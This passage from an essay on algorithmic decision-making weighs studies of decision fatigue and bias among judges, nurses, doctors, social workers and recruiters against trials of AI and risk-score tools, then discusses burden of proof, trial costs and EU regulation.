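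The same pattern appears well beyond courts. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So if an algorithm forecasts better than a judge, letting the judge overrule it will probably make the results worse, as it did for most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied.

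*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the result may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. Participants often don't find out whether their answers were right, so they can't learn when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This is a fair criticism of using the experiments to judge what people could achieve with AI, but it is less reassuring about courts, where judges rarely get such feedback either.

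### What would show that scores help

The third step in the argument from human error is that judges decide better when they use the tool, which is unproven for the tools now in use. Scores change some decisions, and there is no sign in the field studies that judges stop using their own judgement. But in Dane County, the only one of these courts with a final trial report, the changed decisions led to no measurable benefit.

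Less rigorous studies are more favourable. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the assessment in 2014, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time, so the score may explain only part of these results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37 per cent and the odds of reoffending by 15 per cent. The cut in incarceration is large, enough to lower a jail rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis's authors rated the evidence as weak.

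Full results from Utah could change this conclusion, because judges there have far more room to become lenient than Dane County's officials had. If defendants whose judges saw the score spent fewer days in jail without missing court or being rearrested more often, that would be good evidence that a score can help strict courts. If they spent no less time in jail, perhaps because judges reversed early releases or people paid their bail anyway, the case for the tools would be weaker.

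A trial could also test feedback by showing some judges, every few months, what happened to the people they released against the tool's advice and how their record compared with the tool's at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues' method makes the comparison with the tool possible in courts that assign cases to judges at random. Judges who do badly when they overrule the score might then overrule it less often, and those who do well would have a reason to continue.

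Changing what judges can do with a score may help more. If few defendants respond to bail, a high score for missing court would be more useful for prompting a text message reminder or a lift to the hearing, provided those work better than bail. A trial of this approach would test the score and the response together.

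## The same argument for AI in medicine, child protection, hiring and legal rulings

People also use human error to argue for software outside the criminal courts. They point out that radiologists miss cancers, social workers overlook children in danger, recruiters prefer white-sounding names and judges contradict one another, and conclude that software should help or replace them. These failings are real, but how well a failing is documented is a poor guide to whether software fixes it. Experiments have repeatedly shown that employers discriminate, yet there is little evidence that hiring software makes them discriminate less. In breast screening, the people who read scans don't seem to get worse during a session, but AI support has done well in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

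### Do nurses and doctors decide differently when tired?

Medical researchers have studied decision fatigue more than legal researchers have. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, selected 23 studies, 13 about health care and two about courts. Other researchers have reported that doctors order fewer cancer tests and recommend fewer operations as the day goes on. These findings can be used to argue for software, which does not tire, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

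Most of this research has the same weakness as the Israeli parole study, because patients seen late in the day may differ from those seen early. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), by Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, is the best attempt to avoid this problem. The researchers studied Sweden's telephone medical advice service, where nurses rate each call from 0 (the problem can wait) to 4 (the caller needs care immediately). Nurses typically take about 21 calls per shift with only a few minutes between them, so decision fatigue should appear there if it appears anywhere.

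Andersson and colleagues first explored about 203,000 older judgments to find fair comparisons. They then wrote down exactly what they would test, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Committing to predictions in advance matters because, as with judges, a researcher can nearly always explain a change in either direction as fatigue. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint, and that they would give higher ratings on average.

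They tested both predictions in two situations. The first was between 1 and 5 pm, when nurses finishing the morning shift and nurses starting the afternoon shift take calls from the same queue, and callers reach one group or the other more or less by chance. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the afternoon nurses for about 35 minutes. The second situation was a break with at least five calls in quick succession on each side, where they compared a nurse's calls just before and just after it.

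Nurses near the end of their shift rated calls 0.07 points higher than fresh nurses did, and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7 per cent higher. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Before breaks, both measures moved against the predictions.

Andersson and colleagues calculate that these results were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. This overstates the evidence for no effect, because the calculation treated differences of ten points as plausible on a scale with only four points between bottom and top. Allowing for effects that large can make the results favour no effect even when a small one exists. If the calculation had instead tested for an effect of about the size the study was designed to detect, the urgency result from the overlapping shifts would have been roughly neutral. The comparisons also used only about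 13,400 of the calls.

The estimates make it unlikely that a long shift raises nurses' average rating by more than about 0.15 points, though nurses might fall back on their usual rating a few percentage points more often. The researchers didn't measure how tired the nurses felt and had to infer breaks from gaps between calls. The nurses also use software that guides them through symptoms, which may have kept their judgments steady.

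In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around 8 am, 19.3 per cent at 6 pm and 21.1 per cent at midnight. Many earlier studies would have reported this pattern as decision fatigue, but people who ring at midnight probably have more urgent problems, and ordinary clinics are closed by then.

#### Prescriptions and sick notes

Studies that do find fatigue among doctors usually rely on the time of day or the order of patients. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, used 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian family doctors. They predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs patients ask for and fewer of those that take explaining. For every 15 more patients a doctor saw in a day, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7 per cent, which would move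 a rate of 12 per cent to about 13. The odds of prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, fell by about a fifth, and those for osteoporosis drugs by a quarter. Opioids showed no clear change. Prescriptions for sedatives such as Valium became slightly less common, the opposite of the prediction, though this result was not replicated in an earlier set of visits.

In the raw figures, doctors prescribed antibiotics at 10 per cent of first visits and 16.6 per cent of fortieth visits, a rise roughly three times as large as the adjusted estimate implies. Much of the raw pattern therefore comes from differences between doctors, days and patients. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for what was wrong with them. A parent who rings in the morning about a feverish child may get the last free slot in the afternoon, while a patient who needs a cholesterol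 check books weeks ahead. That alone could produce more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer statin prescriptions late in the day.

Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, analysed two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors gave sick leave at 12.4 per cent of visits at 8 am and 8 per cent at 4 pm. Referrals to emergency departments rose during the morning, dipped after lunch and rose again, which is consistent with fatigue and recovery. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend, unlike in Australia. Gutman and colleagues attribute the fall in sick leave to fatigue, since refusing suits the army and takes less effort. But a sick note is also a quick way to end an appointment, so fatigue could equally explain a rise. The fall could also reflect the tendency of soldiers who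 wake up ill to go to the clinic first thing.

Fatigue may affect doctors, as it may affect judges, but the study with the fairest comparison found the least effect. Anyone selling AI to a hospital on the grounds that its staff get tired would first need to measure the effect of fatigue there.

### Breast screening, where the tool works without the fatigue

A study of breast screening in England weakens the argument that AI should read mammograms because it doesn't tire. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 experts who read the scans of more than a million women. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women, although fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer and psychologists have believed since the Second World War that people miss more targets the longer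 they search. The experts also got faster and raised fewer false alarms, recalling 4.7 per cent of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2 per cent by the 200th woman.

In part of the data, two experts had read the same scans in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the decline was not because the later scans were easier. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that screening services should let experts choose how long to work without a break.

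Fatigue may have more effect on much longer shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their reports contained major errors in 2 per cent of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1 per cent before that. So fatigue can lead to more errors in radiology, but it does not seem to be why screening misses cancers.

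Experts miss cancers even when well rested, and AI can help with that. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, AI sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez reports.

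| | Standard reading | With AI support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers that surface between screenings (second row), which are often ones that the readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if it raised this rate by no more than 20 per cent. The estimate was a 12 per cent fall, with a margin of error from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. So AI support passed, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces these cancers.

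Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those also raises the share in the third row. Reassuringly, the improvement was in invasive cancers rather than the earliest kind, which are more often harmless. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

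Other screening studies have found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by about 4 per cent in another trial, and that AI support raised it by 14 per cent in Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan. The benefit seems to depend on how a country already reads its scans and how it uses the AI.

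#### When doctors have to weigh the advice

The evidence is weaker where a doctor has to reason from a whole case. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Current models are much stronger, but they would not help much if doctors still failed to use good advice, as most bail judges did when they overruled an algorithm.

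Doctors may also lose skill when they rely on AI. In colonoscopy, AI highlights growths that can turn into cancer. One trial found that doctors detected these growths in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI and 40.4 per cent without it. In a different study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after their clinics began using it routinely. That study only compared periods before and after, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, using the tool would increase the human error that justified adopting it.

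### Child protection in Allegheny County

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, an official must decide, often within an hour, whether to send an investigator. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide since August 2016. It combines more than 100 facts from county records, including earlier reports about the family, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care, into a score from 1 to 20. The score now estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. Staff see the highest score of any child in the household. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, unless a supervisor overrules this. Officials must investigate every report of abuse, so the tool affects only the other reports, which are mostly about neglect.

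Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) made the case for the tool in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Before the county introduced the tool, staff closed the reports on one in four of the children whom the model would have flagged for investigation. Of the children the model rated highest risk, half of those investigated were in foster care within two years, and nine in ten of those not investigated were reported again. Staff investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 per cent of those led to foster care.

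These figures suggest that staff were missing something, but they measure past decisions partly against the tool's own scores. The outcomes also depend on the county's own actions, since a family it watches closely is more likely to have a child removed. Allegheny County DHS responds that a judge decides on removals and that all sides have lawyers. Its hospital data are better evidence because doctors, not social workers, recorded them. The rate of hospital visits for self-inflicted injuries was 0.65 per cent among children who scored 20 and 0.03 per cent among those who scored 1.

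In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that technical choices in the tool's design work as policy decisions. For example, the tool shows the highest score in the household. A family with five children has five chances of a high score, so this choice tends to send investigators to larger families.

#### What the evaluations found

The county commissioned two evaluations from researchers at Stanford University. It decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, so the researchers compared children reported before and after the tool's introduction. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives the first results. The share of reported children whom staff investigated had been falling, and with the tool it largely levelled off. More of the investigated children turned out to need help.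 Children whose cases staff closed without an investigation were as likely as before to be reported again within two months, though those aged four to six were slightly more likely. The researchers found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent, but they had enough data on only 11 of them. Staff overruled the default investigation in 39 per cent of the cases where it applied.

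The county had changed other rules at the same time, including which families staff must visit, so the first evaluation can't show how much the tool contributed. The second can partly do so by using reports of abuse, which the tool did not influence, as a comparison. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Phase 2* (2024) reports that the share of investigated neglect cases that staff kept open for services fell by 20 per cent. The share for abuse cases fell by 18 per cent, so the tool probably had little to do with the drop in neglect cases. Repeat reports became rarer after reports of neglect and more common after reports of abuse, which is more encouraging. But the period after the tool's introduction ran from October 2019 to March 2021, much of it during the pandemic.

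Race has been the main point of dispute. A Medical Xpress news story (2022) reported that the tool acting alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that staff reduced this disparity by overruling the tool. The county never planned to let the tool act alone, so the more useful comparison is between staff with the tool and staff without it.

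*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after child protection staff began using a tool that scores reports of maltreatment. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The gap was still 9 to 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, which is good evidence of human bias. The tool cut the overall gap in investigations by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or about half. Both reductions came mostly from reports with scores high enough to make an investigation the default.

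Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, so an independent check would be useful. An earlier version of the study put the reduction in the removal gap at 73 per cent instead of 48, according to Allegheny County DHS. But both versions found a reduction, which contradicts the fear that the tool would make racial disparities worse.

Staff also seem able to notice when the tool is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how the county's call screeners use the score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, a technical fault had produced some incorrect scores, and screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones.

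#### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence comes from a similar tool in a Colorado county. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used a sample of 4,681 and randomly chose the families for which teams of social workers could consult a score from 1 to 20. Workers could ignore the score, and no score, however high, made an investigation the default. They looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

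Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records, which the child protection agency doesn't control. Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Workers investigated the same share of families as before, and did not investigate more of the families with high scores, but they investigated more children who were at risk of harm and fewer who were not.

Notes from the teams' discussions may explain how a risk score could help without sending investigators to the highest-risk families. Based on these notes, Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed, such as a new adult in the home, and on whether a visit would help. That last question is close to the one Imai and colleagues think bail scores should answer. Grimon and Mills also estimate that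 workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, the opposite of the usual result for bail judges who overrule an algorithm.

The results on race are less certain. Allegheny County DHS cites this trial as showing a statistically significant 56 per cent reduction in racial gaps in hospital admissions. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills report that the gaps in harm roughly halved, but the result was not statistically significant. They urge particular caution about the results for Black children, who made up only 4 per cent of the sample.

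Human error is well documented in child protection too. In California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. The argument from human error may hold up best in this field, but only for a tool that informs a team of social workers and leaves the decision to them. The single trial, in one county, also needs repeating, especially since the developers of the Allegheny tool worked on the tool it tested as well.

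### Hiring discrimination and hiring software

Researchers can test employers for bias by sending them invented applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names like Emily and Greg got a response about 9.7 per cent of the time, and those with names like Lakisha and Jamal about 6.5 per cent. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported on about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They found a smaller gap of about 2 percentage points, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of it.

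Names are assigned to applications at random, so only the name can explain the gap in employers' first replies. This evidence is far stronger than any on tired judges, because nobody randomly assigned their cases to test the effect of fatigue. But the hiring evidence covers only those first replies, not who got the job.

Software might not treat Lakisha better, because an algorithm that learns from a company's past decisions can learn its prejudices. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this with applications to a large company. An algorithm trained in the usual way, to pick the people most like earlier successful candidates, chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. It also chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. A second algorithm, which gave extra weight to applicants of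 kinds the company knew little about, improved both the quality and the diversity of the selection. So software can reduce disparities if its designers aim for that, but a company that simply buys accurate predictions may make them worse.

Language models have similar problems. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that match CVs to job descriptions and found that they favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of the tests. Those models are old now, but the method still works, and it is much cheaper to use on software than on employers because an auditor can submit the same CV under thousands of names in an afternoon. This supports Cathy O'Neil's point that an algorithm's unfairness can at least be measured, provided the vendor allows the test.

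The best trial of AI in use tested job interviews. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. After AI interviews, applicants were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 17 per cent more likely to still be in the job a month later. This is strong evidence that AI can run a good interview. But the trial doesn't show that AI reduces racial discrimination, because any prejudices the recruiters had could still affect their decisions.

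American courts are now considering whether hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its screening tools rejected him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. That ruling was about who could join the case, not whether the software discriminates. A rejection by software is evidence of discrimination only if similar younger applicants did better.

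### Language models and legal rulings

Supporters of letting AI help to decide cases still commonly cite the hungry judge effect, according to *AI, Judges and Judgement* by Robert Buckland, a former British justice secretary. He lists it with the studies of weather and football, though the weather effect has since shrunk to almost nothing. His better example is from American asylum cases, in which one judge accepted 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another accepted 88 per cent. Even a strict and a lenient judge should not differ that much if their cases are similar.

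Buckland thinks AI could apply the law more consistently, but warns that a model trained on past rulings would copy the prejudices in them, which might be harder to notice than one judge's bias.

*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an invented appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. Both experiments varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported him. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Asking the model to behave more like a human judge made no difference.

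Posner and Saran's 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a different experiment, in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so about half the time.

On the narrow task of applying a clear rule to agreed facts, current models therefore seem to be better than judges. This result is stronger than any comparison between COMPAS and a judge, and it doesn't depend on judges being tired. It is less clear that models would make better rulings, because a judge who departs from precedent may have misread the law or may be trying to avoid a result they think unjust. Some people want judges to avoid unjust results this way, and others consider it an abuse. Posner and Saran's results can't settle whether the rulings would be better, since they measure only how closely models and judges follow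 the rule.

The experiments also start from settled facts, whereas in real cases the parties often agree on the law and disagree about what happened, and a judge has to decide whom to believe. Models can also be inconsistent. In 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme reported that leading models of the time sometimes changed sides when asked the same hard legal question again.

#### Pilots and mistakes

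Relying on a 2019 magazine article, Buckland wrote that Estonia was exploring "robot judges" for claims under €7,000. The Estonian justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing them. Real projects are more cautious. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided from documents alone. It drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing the award. The documents-only requirement limits the AI to cases like those in the experiments, where nobody needs to judge a witness.

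Human review is the weak point. In 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained errors after members of their staff had used AI to draft them. The usual checks had failed to catch the errors before the rulings were issued. An arbitrator who reads dozens of fluent drafts a week, nearly all of them correct, will find it hard to stay alert for the one that is wrong. Decision fatigue, if it is real, would do the most damage in this kind of review.

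There seems to be no published trial of real rulings made with and without AI drafts. The results would be harder to judge than those of the MASAI trial, because a cancer missed on a scan eventually shows up, but no later event shows whether a ruling was wrong. An arbitration service could still give arbitrators AI drafts in a random half of cases, then ask a panel of experienced arbitrators who don't know which cases had drafts to decide all of them from the file. If the awards made with drafts agreed with the panel more often than those made without, that would be evidence that the drafts improve decisions. The service could also plant errors in a few drafts for invented cases and count how many the arbitrators catch.

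## How much evidence should come before deployment

A trial of AI drafts would take a year or more. Few organisations want to wait for evidence, and an arbitration service that already believes in its software may not either. Kentucky's judges used risk scores for decades before researchers measured the scores' effect on bail. While the evidence is missing, somebody has to decide whether a tool can be used until critics show that it does harm, or must stay out of use until its sponsor shows that it helps.

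### Who has to prove what

Some writers compare the algorithm with the person who would otherwise decide. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), Cass Sunstein, a law professor and co-author of *Noise*, uses the New York bail results to argue that a well-built algorithm avoids mistakes that judges keep making. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan adds that software is easier to fix than people. His newspaper essay *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) compares his experiment with invented CVs to a later study of software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

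The hospital software underestimated how sick Black patients were because it predicted the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Mullainathan's team worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Nobody has a comparable way to correct bias in human recruiters.

If such tools work, delaying them harms people. Suppose a score would let a court release 20 more harmless people in every 1,000 hearings. A court with 10,000 hearings a year that waits three years to adopt the score would keep 600 harmless people in jail whom it could have released. None of them would know that the score would have freed them, whereas a harmless person whom the software wrongly flags may end up in the newspapers.

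This view requires more evidence than the phrase "humans are biased too" suggests, because showing that a tool beats the status quo means measuring both. Sunstein and Mullainathan accept this. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), written with Jon Kleinberg and Jens Ludwig, they expect algorithms to make discrimination easier to detect, but only if regulation makes firms keep their data and records of how they built the model. Mullainathan's team could find the flaw in the hospital software because a hospital gave them its records, but Loomis had no such access to test COMPAS.

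The opposing view puts the burden of proof on whoever builds or deploys the tool. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue for it in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use "predictive optimization" to mean making decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions of their futures. They examined eight such systems, including COMPAS, and found that the same objections applied to all of them. One is that an accurate forecast need not lead to a good decision, as with defendants whose behavior bail would not change. Another is that nobody will catch a mistaken score unless the person who disputes it gets a proper hearing before someone who can overturn it, and that hearing may cost about as much as the tool saved.

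Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues point out in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that debates about whether a system is fair tend to assume that it works, and many deployed systems don't. For example, hundreds of American hospitals had a sepsis alarm built into their software when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in 2021. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. The fact that doctors miss some cases of sepsis was not evidence that the alarm would catch them.

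Software can also repeat the same mistake across many employers, which people seldom do. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one in five good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all five has about a one in 3,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same software and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is one in five. Real recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes overlap and the true gap is smaller. Still, applying to another firm after a wrong rejection helps less when every firm uses the same program.

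#### A fair hearing as well as an accurate one

Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, accepts that judges are biased but denies that this makes human and automated decisions equally problematic. Her argument rests on research into what makes people regard a legal procedure as fair. In laboratory studies, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker found that people preferred procedures that gave them more control over presenting their case, whether they won or lost. The psychologist Tom Tyler later described four things people look for:

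- voice, a chance to put their side even if it won't change the result
- trust that the authority is trying to be fair
- standing, which means polite treatment as a full member of society
- neutrality, or even-handed treatment

A more accurate score could improve neutrality but weaken the other three elements of procedural fairness. A prisoner can tell a judge that his last disciplinary offence was a misunderstanding, but a weighted sum can't take his explanation into account. If the judge has already seen a high score, the prisoner may feel that he is arguing with a decision already made. Losing parties accept a ruling more readily when they think the procedure was fair, so weakening these elements matters even to someone who cares only about results.

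The research Lopes describes compared human procedures with one another and measured how fair they seemed, but a procedure can seem fair and still often go wrong. The status quo also matters, because a prisoner who comes up last, without a lawyer, for a six-minute hearing already has very little voice.

Both sides would compare the tool with the person it assists, but they disagree about what to do before anyone has made that comparison. The decision should depend on how large the human error is, how many errors the tool adds, and how easily a court could withdraw it.

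### The same tool against a small effect and a large one

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 parole hearings, a third take place late in a session, when tired judges refuse some people they would have released earlier in the session. The court buys a tool that prevents half of these refusals but causes 30 other errors, for example by leading judges to refuse people they would rightly have released.

| | Effect of 6 points | Effect of 30 points |
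| --- | --- | --- |
| Late hearings | 333 | 333 |
| Releases lost to fatigue | 20 | 100 |
| Losses the tool prevents | 10 | 50 |
| Errors the tool adds | 30 | 30 |
| Result | 20 more errors | 20 fewer errors |

The smaller effect is about what researchers found at American arraignments, and the larger one resembles the raw gap in the longest Israeli sessions. In general:

net gain = hearings × share heard late × size of effect × share prevented − errors added

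With these figures, the tool prevents as many errors as it adds when the effect is 18 points. If the effect is six points, even a tool that eliminated fatigue altogether would prevent 20 errors and add 30. Anyone who cites tired judges to justify a tool therefore needs a good estimate of how much tiredness matters, not just evidence that it does.

The table counts every error as equally bad, which a court may not accept. It also treats each late refusal as a mistake, although the early rulings might have been too lenient. The tool also helps and harms different people. Its 30 errors could fall on prisoners heard first thing in the morning, whom the judge's fatigue would not have affected.

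A defender of the tool could fairly reply that it might also correct errors that fatigue doesn't cause. If it also prevented 25 errors caused by differences between judges, it would do slightly more good than harm even in the first column. That is a reason to base the case for the tool on those differences, which researchers have documented better than fatigue, and then to show that judges' decisions become more alike when they see the score.

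#### What a trial costs the people in it

Suppose a state with 20,000 hearings a year can't tell which column describes it. It could give the tool to every judge at once, or provide it in a randomly chosen half of hearings for a year.

If the tool is helpful, the half of the trial without it suffers 200 errors that the tool would have prevented. If the tool is harmful, the trial prevents 200 errors in the first year and 400 in each later year that the state would otherwise have kept using the tool without noticing the harm. Over ten years that comes to 3,800. Skipping the trial makes sense only if the state thinks the tool is far more likely to be helpful than harmful.

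Small courts can't run a large enough trial alone. If about 30% of rulings are wrong, a trial needs roughly 16,000 hearings to reliably detect a change of two percentage points. Several counties would have to run the same trial together, which is one reason such trials are rare.

### Simpler remedies

Courts usually have options besides adopting the tool or doing nothing. Meier and colleagues suggest that "simple interventions, such as mandating breaks for judges" might prevent the effect they found. Suppose breaks prevented only a quarter of the losses in the example. They would save five releases in the first column and 25 in the second. Because they would add no errors, they would do better than the tool in both cases, even though the tool prevents twice as many losses.

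Breaks take time. At 25 hearings a day, 1,000 hearings take 40 days. An extra 15 minutes each day adds up to ten hours, enough for 100 six-minute hearings. Unless judges sit a little longer, some prisoners will wait longer for a decision. Breaks may also achieve nothing, as the flat release rates after lunch in the American arraignment data suggest. But a useless break would only lose the court some time, without causing it to jail anyone.

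A court can also change the order of cases. Meier and colleagues report that the prison service set the order when they collected their data, but that a body within Israel's court administration now does. A random order would not restore any lost releases, but it would stop the losses from falling mainly on one kind of prisoner. Hearing prisoners without lawyers first would go further.

Simple remedies for other errors, such as published guidelines for judges or text reminders for defendants, need testing too, because even a sensible remedy can backfire. In France, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015) tested anonymous CVs, which hide the name that triggers discrimination. Firms that received them became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The researchers think the firms that volunteered had been making allowances for those candidates and could no longer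 identify them.

A court can reasonably require less evidence before trying rest breaks for judges than before adopting a risk score. If the breaks don't help, the court can drop them the following month. But a risk score changes what officials write in a person's file, and that file may affect them for years.

### When a finding is solid enough to act on

Chatziathanasiou proposes that lawyers who want to base a reform on social science should ask whether the knowledge is consolidated. This can happen through replication, through a meta-analysis of many studies, or when a field grows large enough for its members to check one another's work closely. A single study can still be a useful alarm, and he thinks it would be a mistake either to ignore it or to rebuild a legal system around it.

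The evidence for the hungry judge effect is only partly sufficient, because the 2025 replication was not independent. The evidence that formulas predict at least as well as experts is easily sufficient, with well over a hundred studies from many fields. The temperature effect looked settled until someone outside the original team rebuilt the data, which shows the risk of acting on a finding too early.

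Meta-analysis helps only if the studies don't all share a flaw. If weak cases tended to come up late in ten courts, for example, this would produce a false fatigue effect of ten points in each. Pooling the ten studies would give the same estimate with a much smaller margin of error, so the false effect would look more certain.

He applies his test mainly to evidence about the problem, but it should also cover evidence about the remedy. A legislature could have excellent evidence that judges are inconsistent and none that a particular score helps. Evidence about a remedy in one place is also a poor guide to its effects elsewhere. The Public Safety Assessment was harsh by Dane County's standards and lenient by Utah's, so a result from one would have been misleading in the other. Consolidated evidence from elsewhere can justify trying a tool, but a court still has to check it against its own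 judges.

Chatziathanasiou sensibly leaves it to lawyers to decide how well established the evidence for a given reform must be. Louisiana's rule, under which a score alone can bar a prisoner from parole, ought to require far firmer evidence than would be needed for a report that a judge may disregard.

### What the rules ask for in late 2026

#### The European Union

The EU regulates AI according to the risk it poses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime. Article 5 of the Act limits this ban to predictions based only on profiling a person or assessing their personality. Software that supports an official's own assessment, based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, is legal but counts as high-risk. A European version of COMPAS would probably be high-risk rather than banned,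 depending on how much of the score came from the criminal record. Tools that sort job applications and AI that helps judges interpret the law or apply it to the facts are also high-risk.

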